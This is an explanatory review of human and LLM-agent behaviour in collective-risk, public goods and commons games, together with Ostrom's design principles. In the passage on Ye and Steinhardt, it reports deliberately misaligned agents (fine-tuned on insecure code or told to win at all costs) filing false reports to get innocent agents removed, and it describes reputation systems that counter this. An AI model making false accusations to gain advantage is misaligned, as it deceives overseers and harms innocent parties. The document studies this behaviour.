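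Risk aversion that strong cannot explain the payments made at zero risk under the standard prompt. It also does not fit GPT-5.6 Luna well, which paid 20 units at 10% risk but only 7.7 when told that only its own cash mattered. A player paying because of risk aversion should not have cut its payment after that instruction. Risk aversion could still explain what Claude and Gemini paid when the goal was stated.

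Huynh and colleagues also tested whether the models misjudged the odds. In each of 150 further self-play games, they asked one player which plan brings more cash on average: giving 2 units every round and meeting the target, or giving nothing and missing it. They asked in separate calls that had no effect on play. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. At 10% risk, these three models nearly always answered in the first and fifth rounds that giving nothing brings more cash, yet the players questioned gave 20.1 units on average, compared with 20.3 at 90% risk.

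The gap between the models' answers and their play does not necessarily show inconsistency, because the question asked about average cash and the standard prompt did not make cash the goal. A very risk-averse player could also answer correctly and still contribute. Qwen3-235B's behavior is harder to explain this way. It answered that giving nothing brings more cash even at 90% risk, where giving nothing is worth 4 units on average and the other plan is worth 20, and then it gave 18.

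Some payments made after the group had reached the target could be due to errors in adding up the pot, since the prompt listed individual contributions but no running total. At least one model could do the sum, because in the last round Claude's players gave nothing 89% of the time when the pot already held 120 units and 12% when it did not. A prompt that printed the total would show how much of Grok's overpayment comes from losing count, but Huynh and colleagues did not test one. Adding errors cannot explain giving at zero risk, where the total does not matter. Grok's overpayment also depends on phrasing, since one rewording with the same rules and hints lowered its average from 35.1 units to 20.6.

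### Playing beside fixed partners

Copies of one model that all give 2 units a round might be responding to one another or ignoring one another. To find out which, Huynh and colleagues put a single agent among five programs with fixed rules, without telling it they were programs. The programs gave 0, 2 or 4 units in every round, or copied the group's average, which in practice also meant giving 2.

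The group cannot meet the target when the agent's partners are programs that never give, and it meets the target without the agent's help when they are programs that always give 4. In both cases the agent does best to give nothing, and after about six rounds it can work out from the history that nothing more it gives will affect whether the group meets the target. The table separates what each agent gave before and after that point.

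| Model | Partners give 0: before / after | Partners give 2: total | Partners give 4: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 / 0.1 | 21.1 | 14.2 / 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 / 0.2 | 20.0 | 10.9 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 / 0.0 | 20.0 | 4.5 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 / 12.1 | 18.1 | 12.3 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 / 11.1 | 29.9 | 16.7 / 16.2 |

Early contributions can be reasonable because an agent has to find out what its partners will do, but later ones are not. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped contributing later on. Qwen and Grok continued, and Qwen contributed more when the group had no hope of succeeding than when its partners contributed their share.

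These agents therefore respond to their partners. For every model except Grok, the type of partner accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in giving across the three fixed amounts, while risk, including its interaction with partner type, accounted for at most 5%. For a player who always made the most profitable choice, risk would have accounted for half of the variation. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the least when its partners were the most generous, so the response is not simply conditional cooperation.

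The agents gave something in all 1,000 games. They did as well as possible in 186 games, and in each of those the best choice was to give the fair share of exactly 20 units.

### One missing payment

In groups of different models, one model's fixed habit can make the whole group miss its target. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The pot typically held 108 units before the last round, so the group would reach the target if every player paid 2 more. Across all the mixed groups in that position, Qwen withheld its payment 92% of the time and Gemini 0.1%.

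At 90% risk, Qwen reduces the whole group's expected payoff from 120 units to about 12 by saving 2 units. Of the 323 failed mixed groups that included Qwen, 298 would have succeeded if the Qwen players had given 2 units in the last round instead of nothing and everyone else had played the same way.

Groups of five Claude players and one Qwen player reached the target in all 30 games, because Claude tends to give slightly more than its share, which can make up for a partner that gives too little. When all the players are Claude, this excess counts as waste and lowers efficiency to 94% at 90% risk.

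Being ahead can also make a group fail. When GPT-5.6 Luna played with its own copies, the group succeeded in 92% of the 99 games where the pot held exactly 108 units before the last round, but in only 27% of the 26 games where it held 110 to 118. With the larger pot, each player could skip its payment if the other five paid, and too many skipped at once.

Users who switch to whichever model earns more could make such failures common. Within one group, the player who gives less always has the higher expected payoff, because all six share the same pot and the same lottery. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to simulate this imitation. In a population of six, imitation favoured Qwen, and at 90% risk the resulting groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, with groups of six drawn at random, imitation favoured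 Gemini at 50% and 90% risk, probably because players in a larger population can also earn more than players in other groups. At 90% risk, six Gemini players keep 20 units each, while six Qwen players have an expected payoff of about 2 each.

Willis and colleagues found that imitation favoured selfish strategies in larger groups, including in their own collective-risk game. In each round, every player gets 2 units if at least half the group contributes, and a player who does not contribute gets 1 unit more. This finding is compatible with that of Huynh and colleagues, who enlarged the population but kept the groups at six, whereas Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups. In a group of 64, contributing increases a player's own payoff only when exactly 31 others contribute, so a selfish player will seldom have reason to do it.

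## Punishment and reward among people and among agents

In the collective-risk game, a player whose partners contribute too little can only contribute more or give up. Many other experiments let players pay to reduce another player's earnings, which is called costly punishment.

In a standard public goods game with four players, each token given returns 0.4 tokens to every player. If three players give all 20 of their tokens and the fourth gives nothing, the free-rider earns 12 tokens more than by giving 20. If each token spent on a fine takes 3 tokens from its target, spending five tokens turns that gain into a loss. If one contributor pays for the fine and the free-rider responds by giving 20 in the next round, each of the three contributors gets 8 more tokens from the larger pot. This covers the punisher's cost, but the other two contributors get the same benefit without paying for the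 fine. Each contributor would therefore prefer somebody else to impose it. In *Reciprocity* (2012), Guala, a philosopher of social science, calls this a "second-order" social dilemma, because the fine is itself a public good.

If all players are selfish, know that the others are too, and know which round is the last, the option to fine should not change how they play. No pot follows the last round, so nobody would pay to fine another player then. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first, as it does for the lake.

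### Fines that bring the payer nothing

Players in the Indiana commons also paid to fine others, but their groups stayed together and did not know how many rounds remained, so a player who paid for a fine could still benefit from it later. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) removed the possibility of that later benefit. The paper was published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000 and became the model for many later studies.

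In the main sessions, 112 people played the standard game for ten rounds with fines and ten rounds without. Some stayed in the same group of four, while others changed groups at random after every round. The computer shuffled the order of the listed contributions so that nobody could follow one person from round to round. Players also never learned who had fined them.

Each penalty point removed 10% of the target's income for the round. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, but the price per point rose as more were assigned, and ten cost 30 in total. If one player free-rode completely while the other three contributed fully, three points cut the free-rider's income for the round from 44 tokens to 30.8, just below the 32 that player would have earned by contributing fully. A single contributor who assigned all three points paid 4 tokens. If the three contributors assigned one point each,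 each paid 1 token.

Without fines, between 53% and 75% of players gave nothing in the last round. With fines, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of the endowment, depending on the condition, and in the fixed groups 82.5% of players gave all 20 tokens in the last round. People also fined strangers they would almost certainly never meet again, and the less a player gave compared with the rest of the group, the larger the fines.

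### Moving to the group that punishes

Fehr and Gächter's players had no way to avoid the fines. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in which players chose whether to be subject to them. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes how 84 players, in seven populations of 12, played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, a player joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. Each group then played its own public goods game, with 20 tokens per player and a multiplier of 1.6. Everyone received another 20 tokens afterwards, which players in the sanctioning group could spend on fines or rewards. Each token spent on a fine took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1.

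| | Sanctions, round 1 | Sanctions, round 30 | No sanctions, round 1 | No sanctions, round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of players | 37% | 93% | 63% | 7% |
| Average contribution (tokens) | 12.7 | 19.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| Average payoff (tokens) | 38.1 | about 51 | 44.4 | 40 |

Joining the sanctioning group was a disadvantage at first. In the first round, free-riders earned 30.2 tokens there and 49.7 in the other group, and fines also lowered the sanctioning group's average payoff. About 13% of all players both gave at least 15 tokens and fined low contributors in that round. These players drove contributions up, and from the fifth round onward, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free-riders in the other group.

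Financial motives explain why people moved to the sanctioning group, but not why they then paid to fine others. About 63% of those who switched always fined somebody immediately after arriving. Fining cost them less as contributions rose, because there was less to punish and more people shared the cost. In the last ten rounds, contributors who fined others earned only 1.3% less than contributors who did not, so the second-order dilemma had become very small but had not disappeared.

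Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In five of them, most players ended up in the sanctioning group, and its members gave and earned significantly more than players outside it. In Oxford, only 64% of players chose the sanctioning group in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw its advantage in earnings was not significant. Even in the five successful replications, last-round contributions in the sanctioning group ranged from 10.7 tokens in Valencia to 19.8 in Zurich.

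### Rewards without fines

Players in the 2006 experiment assigned 1.66 tokens of fines for every token of rewards. Only the fines seem to have raised contributions. Each one-token fine went with an increase of 0.44 tokens in the target's next contribution, while rewards had a slightly negative effect that was not significant.

Gürerk tested fines and rewards separately in a later experiment with 168 people. In eight populations, the alternative to the group without sanctions allowed only fines, and in six it allowed only rewards. In the first round, 76% of those offered the rewarding group joined it, while only 31% of those offered the fining group did. But contributions in the fining group rose from 13.2 tokens to 20.0 by the last round. In the rewarding group, they rose temporarily from 7.9 but ended at 7.0.

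These rewards were generous, since the highest possible payoff of 92 tokens implies that each token spent on a reward gave its recipient 3. Even so, the share of members who rewarded someone at least as cooperative as themselves fell from 79% in the first five rounds to 30% in the last five. Members have to pay for a reward every time somebody contributes, whereas a credible threat of a fine costs them nothing while everyone contributes.

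### Cities where people punished the generous

Players can also fine the wrong people. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the four-player game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, with and without fines. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each fine cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the person fined. The table gives average contributions out of 20 for eight of the cities.

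| City | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

People punished free-riders to a fairly similar degree across cities. Antisocial punishment, in which a player fines someone who gave at least as much as they did, varied more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities people fined high contributors as harshly as low ones. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its players contributed, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities. In five cities, contributions did not increase significantly when players could fine each other.

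Revenge is the most likely motive for antisocial punishment. People who had been fined in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. They did not know who had fined them, but they had good reason to suspect high contributors. Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. These correlations come from a small number of student samples and don't establish that weak rule of law causes antisocial punishment, but they show that a human baseline can depend heavily on where researchers recruited the participants.

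### Whether real communities punish this way

Guala accepts the laboratory results but distinguishes a narrow reading of them from a wide one. On the narrow reading, the experiments measure people's inclination to punish others at their own expense. On the wide reading, they also reproduce the mechanism that sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. Guala rejects the wide reading for lack of evidence. He finds no good case of a small egalitarian society that enforces cooperation through costly punishment by individuals. Historical communities that managed shared resources typically used institutions that coordinated punishment and made it less burdensome. People can also stop cooperating with a cheat, which protects them rather than leaving them worse off, though this works best in small groups whose members expect to deal with one another for a long time.

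Fehr and Gächter offered examples from outside the laboratory. During the 1984 British miners' strike, mining communities boycotted shops and expelled strike-breakers from football teams and choirs. Whole communities carried out this punishment together, so it fits Guala's account better than it fits a game in which each player decides alone whether to pay to punish.

Casari (2012), in *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment*, replied that the field evidence is hard to interpret and that concern for others probably plays a part in the field too. In Gürerk's experiment, for example, players used sanctions less over time while contributions stayed high. An observer who visited a similar community after years of cooperation might see almost no punishment and wrongly conclude that the threat of it had never mattered. Guala (2012), in *Strong reciprocity is real*, concedes that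 missing evidence does not rule out costly punishment as a cause of cooperation, but maintains that nobody has yet demonstrated its effect outside the laboratory.

### Agents in Gürerk's game

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of seven copies of the same model play the 2006 game for 15 rounds. The endowments, the multiplier of 1.6 and the prices of fines and rewards were the same as for people. In the table below, five of the nine model rows are for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These rows cover the two o1 models and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort.

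| Players | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Fines per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
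| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models by how their contributions changed over the rounds. The four models without extended reasoning became more cooperative or stayed at a high level. Contributions from o1-mini declined to zero. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini kept contributing a fixed amount, such as 10 tokens, whatever happened. Both o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between giving and free-riding. This last pattern comes from one run of each model, because further runs were too expensive, so those two games may have been unusual. The other models had five runs each. The contrast between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini largely persisted when the researchers changed the game's parameters or presented it as a story.

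Every model assigned fewer fines than rewards, the reverse of what people did. But a fine removes 3 tokens and a reward adds 1. If the ratio of fines to rewards counts tokens spent, as it does for people, four of the models still took more from one another than they gave. On that reading, o3-mini at high effort spent 0.88 tokens on fines for every token it spent on rewards, so its fines removed about 2.6 tokens for every token its rewards added.

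The payoffs show how much these fines cost. Rewards only move tokens from one member to another, so a group that never fines anyone earns

average payoff = 40 + 0.6 × average contribution

Llama's agents should have earned about 51.2 tokens on this formula but earned 46.8. A one-token fine destroys 4 tokens, so the gap implies that each agent spent about 1.1 tokens a round on fines. None of these agents ever gave 5 tokens or fewer, so they were fining agents that had contributed a fair amount. GPT-4o's agents gave 5 tokens less than Llama's but earned the most of any model because they fined nobody. o3-mini's agents at high effort earned less than a group would earn by contributing nothing and fining nobody.

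A low ratio of fines to rewards may also reflect a lack of free-riders rather than a dislike of punishing. In the first round of the human experiment, 16% of the people in the sanctioning group gave 5 tokens or fewer. The four models without extended reasoning produced no such free-riders, so their agents had much less reason to fine anyone.

### Mismatches with the human figures

The human average of 18.3 tokens covers only people in the sanctioning group, over all 30 rounds. People in the other group gave an average of 2.9 tokens. The models' averages cover all agents in both groups, over 15 rounds. The human figure of 93% is the share of people who chose the sanctioning group in the last round, up from 37% in the first, whereas the agents' shares cover the whole game.

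Gürerk's later experiment allows a fairer comparison because he reports averages for all players and for each half of the game. When the alternative group allowed only fines, its members averaged 18.7 tokens over 30 rounds, close to the 2006 average of 18.3. But all players, including those who stayed outside that group, averaged 10.9 tokens in the first 15 rounds and 18.1 in the last 15. Six of the nine models gave more over 15 rounds than the 10.9 tokens people averaged in their first 15. These six include o3-mini at medium and high effort, though the lead for medium effort is negligible and the one for high effort comes from a single run. o1-mini still gave far less, though about as much as the students in Athens gave when they could fine one another.

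Group size also matters. Giving cost the agents less than it cost people, because each token returned 0.23 to its giver in the agents' full group of seven and 0.13 in the people's full group of 12. A larger group also has more people to share the cost of a fine. The models are also old, dating from 2024 and early 2025.

### One determined free-rider

Each group consisted of copies of one model, so Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not test what happens when one agent free-rides among steady contributors. The payoffs suggest that rewards would not stop the free-riding.

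Llama's ratio of 0.06 and its estimated 1.1 tokens of fines imply that each agent gave out roughly 18 of its 20 sanctioning tokens as rewards. Suppose six such agents contribute everything to the pot and reward only contributors. Each gives out 18 tokens and gets about 18 back, so it ends up about where it started. A seventh agent that contributes nothing and neither gives nor receives rewards also keeps its 20 sanctioning tokens, but it earns 47.4 tokens from the first stage, compared with 32 if it had contributed. The rewards don't reduce this gain of 15.4 tokens. Fines would eliminate it, since one token spent by each of the six others would take 18 tokens from the free-rider.

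A shrewder agent would contribute, collect 18 tokens in rewards and give none, ending with 70 tokens instead of 67.4. This doesn't shrink the pot at first, but if the others copy it, the rewards stop and contributing no longer pays. Something similar may have happened in Gürerk's experiment, where the share of players giving rewards fell by more than half and contributions fell too.

The agents could fine one another, and a single free-rider might have led them to do so more often. Llama's agents sometimes argued that a large contribution could influence how others rewarded and punished them, so they took the threat of punishment into account. o1-mini's agents argued that giving nothing was the best strategy where no sanctions existed, and they increasingly chose the group without sanctions. Fines can't discipline an agent that is free to avoid them, and even unavoidable fines don't change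 every model's behaviour. Teo found that punishment had no effect on Qwen 2.5's contributions. A direct test of whether a free-rider prompts more fines would place a scripted one among six agents that had previously only rewarded one another, and count the fines.

### Agents that report one another

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) mixed well-behaved and badly behaved agents. Agents could not fine one another, but they could report a rule-breaker, and the system could then remove it from the game so that it earned nothing more. One of the three settings was a lake with 3,000 fish, where 4 to 20 agents saw one another's past harvests and could send public messages. In the other two, agents competed to market products on social media or to please users as chatbots. All agents received written rules, which for the lake required sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

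Half the agents in each group were bad actors. Ye and Steinhardt made some by training copies of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to fishing or reporting. They made others by instructing the model to win at all costs, with or without hints about misusing reports.

Agents gave up no earnings when they reported others, whether the accusation was true or false. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the agents with bad training accused innocent competitors, and the simplest system, which removed anyone as soon as a report came in, removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. On the lake, the same kind of agent mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was self-interest, since removing a heavy fisher leaves more fish for everyone else, whereas a marketer benefits from the removal of any competitor. Agents told to win by any means made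 false reports on the lake as well, and most of the group was gone within three rounds.

The table shows how well five systems separated rule-breakers from the rest on the lake. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

| Response to a report | Bad training | Told to win at all costs | Told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused at once | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
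| Have a small model check the report first | 3.76 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove the reporter if the report is false | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.45 |
| Weigh reports by the reporter's record | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 4.47 | 1.91 | 2.23 |

The last system gives each agent a reputation based on its *v* confirmed reports and *f* false ones:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

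A new agent starts with a reputation of two thirds, just enough for its report to trigger a check. With *k* = 3, one false report cuts the reputation to a third and a second cuts it to a sixth, so the agent can no longer trigger a check with a single report. An honest agent that makes one mistake can still take part and can recover by reporting accurately. Graduated sanctions in many long-lived commons also start lightly. The system came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of three settings and four kinds of bad actor.

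Removing false reporters worked better against agents told to misuse reports, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. The scores measure only which agents the systems removed. Ye and Steinhardt do not report whether better enforcement left more fish in the lake, or how the agents would have behaved if they had to give up part of their catch to report another agent.

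## Ostrom's design principles and rules that groups make themselves

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the rules, and the players could only decide whether to follow or enforce them. The Indiana groups that chose their own fines and a joint plan were an exception, and they did better than any other groups in the 25-token game. Outside the laboratory, many communities write their own rules for shared pastures, fisheries and canals, and some of those rules have lasted for centuries. Elinor Ostrom set out to find what these communities have in common.

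### From California groundwater to eight principles

Ostrom (1990) traces the project behind *Governing the Commons* to a question that a colleague, Paul Sabatier, asked her in 1981. In the 1960s she had studied how water users near Los Angeles kept seawater out of a groundwater basin, and Sabatier asked why she was so confident, 15 years later, that such arrangements still worked. She had no good answer, so her student William Blomquist went to check. He found that the users' own institutions were still operating and the basins were in much better condition.

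A few basins in one state could not support a general theory. After joining a National Academy of Sciences panel in 1985, Ostrom found many case studies in anthropology, forestry, rural sociology and other fields, which rarely cited work from outside their own field. Her colleagues at Indiana University soon listed nearly 1,000 cases, and later almost 5,000. They selected a much smaller set of studies that were based on long fieldwork and described the resource, the users, the rules they followed and the outcome. They recorded each case on a standard form so that they could compare fisheries with irrigation systems and pastures.

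Janssen recounts that Ostrom originally hoped to identify the particular rules that work best, but she could not find any that reliably produced success. The long-lived commons shared more general features, which she summarised in eight design principles.

| Principle | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | Outsiders can take what the users save |
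| 2. Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to costs | A rule that works in one place can fail in another, and people stop contributing if others get the benefit |
| 3. Most users can take part in changing the rules | Distant rule-makers lack local knowledge |
| 4. Monitors who are users or answer to them | Cheating goes unseen, and guards with no stake in the resource may neglect their work |
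| 5. Graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with the offence | Harsh penalties for small breaches divide a community, while a lack of penalties invites large ones |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Quarrels over a scarce resource can end cooperation |
| 7. Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise | Officials can overturn local rules |
| 8. Several layers of organisation, with small groups inside larger ones | A village cannot manage a whole river by itself |

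The Swiss village of Törbel is one of Ostrom's examples of a long-lasting commons. A rule from 1517 lets villagers send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they can feed through the winter. Winter hay comes from private meadows, so the rule ties each family's use of the commons to land it already has to look after. The rule is also easy to check, because anyone can count cows. A local official can fine families that send too many, and keeps half of each fine.

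In Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, fishers took turns with their large nets so that everyone had a chance at the best times and places. But they could not stop people from adding nets, and officials did not enforce a limit. As the number of nets grew, the same fish were split among more of them, and the income from each net fell. Even a rotation that could divide the catch fairly could not protect incomes without a boundary around the group.

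### Which principles separate success from failure

Twenty years later, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, collected 91 studies published after Ostrom's book and rated each from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.7, but nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.3. Much of the criticism therefore came from theoretical argument rather than field evidence.

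They also coded 77 individual cases as successes or failures and recorded which principles each one satisfied, with principles 1, 2 and 4 each split into two parts. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Principle or part | Present in successes | Present in failures | Cases with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear user boundaries | 94% | 27% | 63 |
| 1B. Clear resource boundaries | 85% | 56% | 42 |
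| 2A. Rules suit local conditions | 100% | 50% | 30 |
| 2B. Benefits in proportion to costs | 92% | 10% | 22 |
| 3. Users help change the rules | 77% | 30% | 49 |
| 4A. Monitors exist | 91% | 36% | 63 |
| 4B. Monitors are users or answer to them | 93% | 11% | 38 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 76% | 37% | 36 |
| 6. Ways to settle disputes | 93% | 57% | 42 |
| 7. Recognised right to organise | 90% | 65% | 51 |
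| 8. Nested layers | 87% | 65% | 51 |

Accountable monitors and proportional benefits best distinguished successes from failures. Nearly all successes had them, compared with about one failure in ten, although only nine or ten failures had data on either. Recognised rights and nested layers were much less informative because most failures had them too. Nested layers were also the only principle whose link with success was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

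Two forests in Nepal illustrate why it matters whom monitors answer to. In Jylachitti, households paid two guards and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards and forest users did not supervise them, and by the end of the study people were overcutting the forest.

Gaps in the data could exaggerate these differences. Cox and colleagues left a principle blank when a case study did not mention it, and a researcher who admired Ostrom's work might have looked harder for her principles in a thriving village. But the 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them at least as strongly as the 60 that explicitly evaluated them, which counts against this explanation.

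Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases with a stricter definition of success, which required a healthy resource and no problems of conflict or trust. Successful cases had on average 8.7 of the 11 parts in the table, and failures had 4.3. Baggio and colleagues state that every case with ten or eleven parts succeeded, but their breakdown by resource gives success rates of 86% for irrigation and 83% for forests at that level. Their measure of success also depended partly on whether users took part in collective choices, which is one of the principles, so some of the association between the principles and success follows from the definition.

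They found that combinations of principles mattered more than any single principle, and that the important combinations depended on the resource. Clear user boundaries mattered most for resources that move, such as tuna. Monitoring mattered more for forests and canal water. For every type of resource, it was important that rules suit local conditions and that users benefit in proportion to what they contribute.

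### Objections to the principles

Ostrom drew the principles mainly from commons that had lasted, so a feature that was also common in failed commons could have been mistaken for a cause of success. But her book also examined failures, and later reviews included enough of them for a comparison. This selection bias is still a partial concern for recognised rights and nested layers, which were common in both successful and failed commons. Success is also hard to define. Barnett et al. (2020) point out in *Defining Success in the Commons* that an outcome that is good for some users may be bad for others, and that keeping a resource healthy may cause social harm. Gari, Newton and colleagues (2017) add in *An Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom's Design Principles* that earlier reviews had neglected young commons and how longevity relates to success.

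Even a strong correlation does not show that a principle protects the resource. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 community-managed forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition. The researchers concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. A healthy resource may also leave people with more time and goodwill for meetings, so meetings could seem to protect a resource that was already healthy. Other critics argue that a deeper cause explains both the rules and the results. Singleton and Taylor, for example, point out that Ostrom's successful groups were communities whose members depended on one another, which could explain both why they adopted good rules and why they followed them.

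Some critics find the principles too rigid. Herders in the Sahel share overlapping grazing areas and negotiate access as they need it, and villagers in a Zimbabwean district preferred long discussions about water to fines. Critics of fixed boundaries generally want boundaries that can shift, not open access. Cox and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete and recommend treating it as a set of features that make success more likely, rather than as a blueprint.

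Most of the cases are also small communities. Cox and colleagues did not test larger systems, though they think dispute resolution, proportional costs and participation could plausibly help there too. They do not claim that communities can solve large environmental problems by themselves.

### An outside rule that did worse than talk

Experiments can avoid the problem of correlation by changing one rule at a time. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000), in *Local environmental control and institutional crowding out*, did this with people in three rural Colombian villages who depended on a real commons. Villagers played in groups of eight and decided how much time to spend collecting firewood. Each gained from the wood they collected, but the resulting erosion harmed the water everyone used.

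All groups first played in silence. Then some could talk before each round. Others could not talk but received a rule that limited each person to the amount that was best for the group. Enforcement was weak, as it often is in remote forests. Each player had a one-in-sixteen chance of being inspected in each round, and paid a modest fine if the inspection showed they had exceeded the limit.

In theory the rule should have raised earnings, since even a small expected fine makes overuse less attractive. People cut back at first but soon began to collect more, and their choices became closer to those of purely selfish players than they had been before the rule. The groups that could talk earned more, although nobody enforced their agreements.

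Cardenas and colleagues concluded that the rule had crowded out people's concern for one another. Villagers had been holding back for the sake of the group, but under the rule they considered whether taking more was worth a small risk of a fine. The result does not show that outside rules always fail. A stricter rule might have worked, and no group had both the rule and a chance to discuss it. Janssen also mentions a study in an authoritarian society in which people complied more with imposed behaviour than with self-governance. But the Colombian result offers one reason participation and recognised rights might matter, beyond the local knowledge that users bring to a rule.

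### Agents that vote on a norm

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a lake around several of Ostrom's principles. Ten agents choose a fishing effort between 0 and 1, and each catch is proportional to the agent's effort and the current stock. The agents do not receive this formula or the rule for regrowth, which is

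next stock = S + r × S × (1 − S/300)

where S is the stock left after fishing and r is 0.6 in a rich lake and 0.2 in a harsh one. Growth is fastest at 150 fish, half the lake's capacity. At that level the rich lake produces 45 new fish a round, or 4.5 per agent, and the harsh one only 15. Every agent has to eat a fixed amount each round, and a run ends when the stock collapses or the first agent starves.

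Gupta and colleagues built in a fixed group, information about everyone's effort and earnings, a penalty that agents could impose, and a vote. In each round every agent proposed a policy in a sentence or two, and the group adopted one by vote. No program enforced the policy, and the agents decided whom to punish. Gupta and colleagues describe punishment as costly, but their parameter list sets its cost to the punisher at zero.

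Groups of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did best in the rich lake and often lasted close to the limit of 50 rounds. In the policies that Gupta and colleagues print, these agents first recommended full effort but cut it to 0.6 by round 10. GPT-4o's agents also started at full effort but did not reach 0.6 until about round 30. By round 40 the DeepSeek agents had voted for a common fund "with contributions based on ability", a version of proportional costs that nobody had suggested to them. But the simulation had no way to transfer fish between agents, so the fund existed only in the policy's wording.

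GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds in the rich lake. Some groups of smaller models that started with conservationist maxims caught too little and starved, so a short run does not always mean the agents depleted the stock. In the harsh lake, the smaller models usually overfished early and collapsed, regardless of their starting maxims.

Gupta and colleagues then removed either the vote or the information that let agents learn from successful neighbours, or both. The figures below are averages over three models, two lakes and three mixtures of starting maxims. The figure for the full version is calculated from the other averages they report.

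| What the agents had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Learning from neighbours only | 17.6 |
| Both | about 23 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |

This is the clearest evidence that collective choice can help agents. Learning from successful neighbours helped little by itself and appears to have reduced the benefit of voting, probably because the agent with the most fish is often the one overfishing. The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With only the vote, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models' groups lasted 32.3.

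The study has no comparable evidence about punishment among language models. Gupta and colleagues turned punishment off only in simulations with simple programmed agents, where the stock fell faster without it.

### Agents that write enforceable laws

Unless a program enforces a policy, it depends on each agent's willingness to follow it. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write rules that are enforced automatically. Five agents fish in a version of the GovSim lake where each needs 7 tons a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. After fishing and talking, the agents can propose laws as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal and shows voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves the law, it runs every round until the agents repeal it.

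Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 122B, running each one five times per condition. The agents could talk in every condition, so the comparison shows what laws add to discussion. In the table, a run counts as free of starvation if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if the group expelled some members.

| Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch at the end (five agents need 35) | Runs free of starvation, no laws | Runs free of starvation, with laws |
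|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

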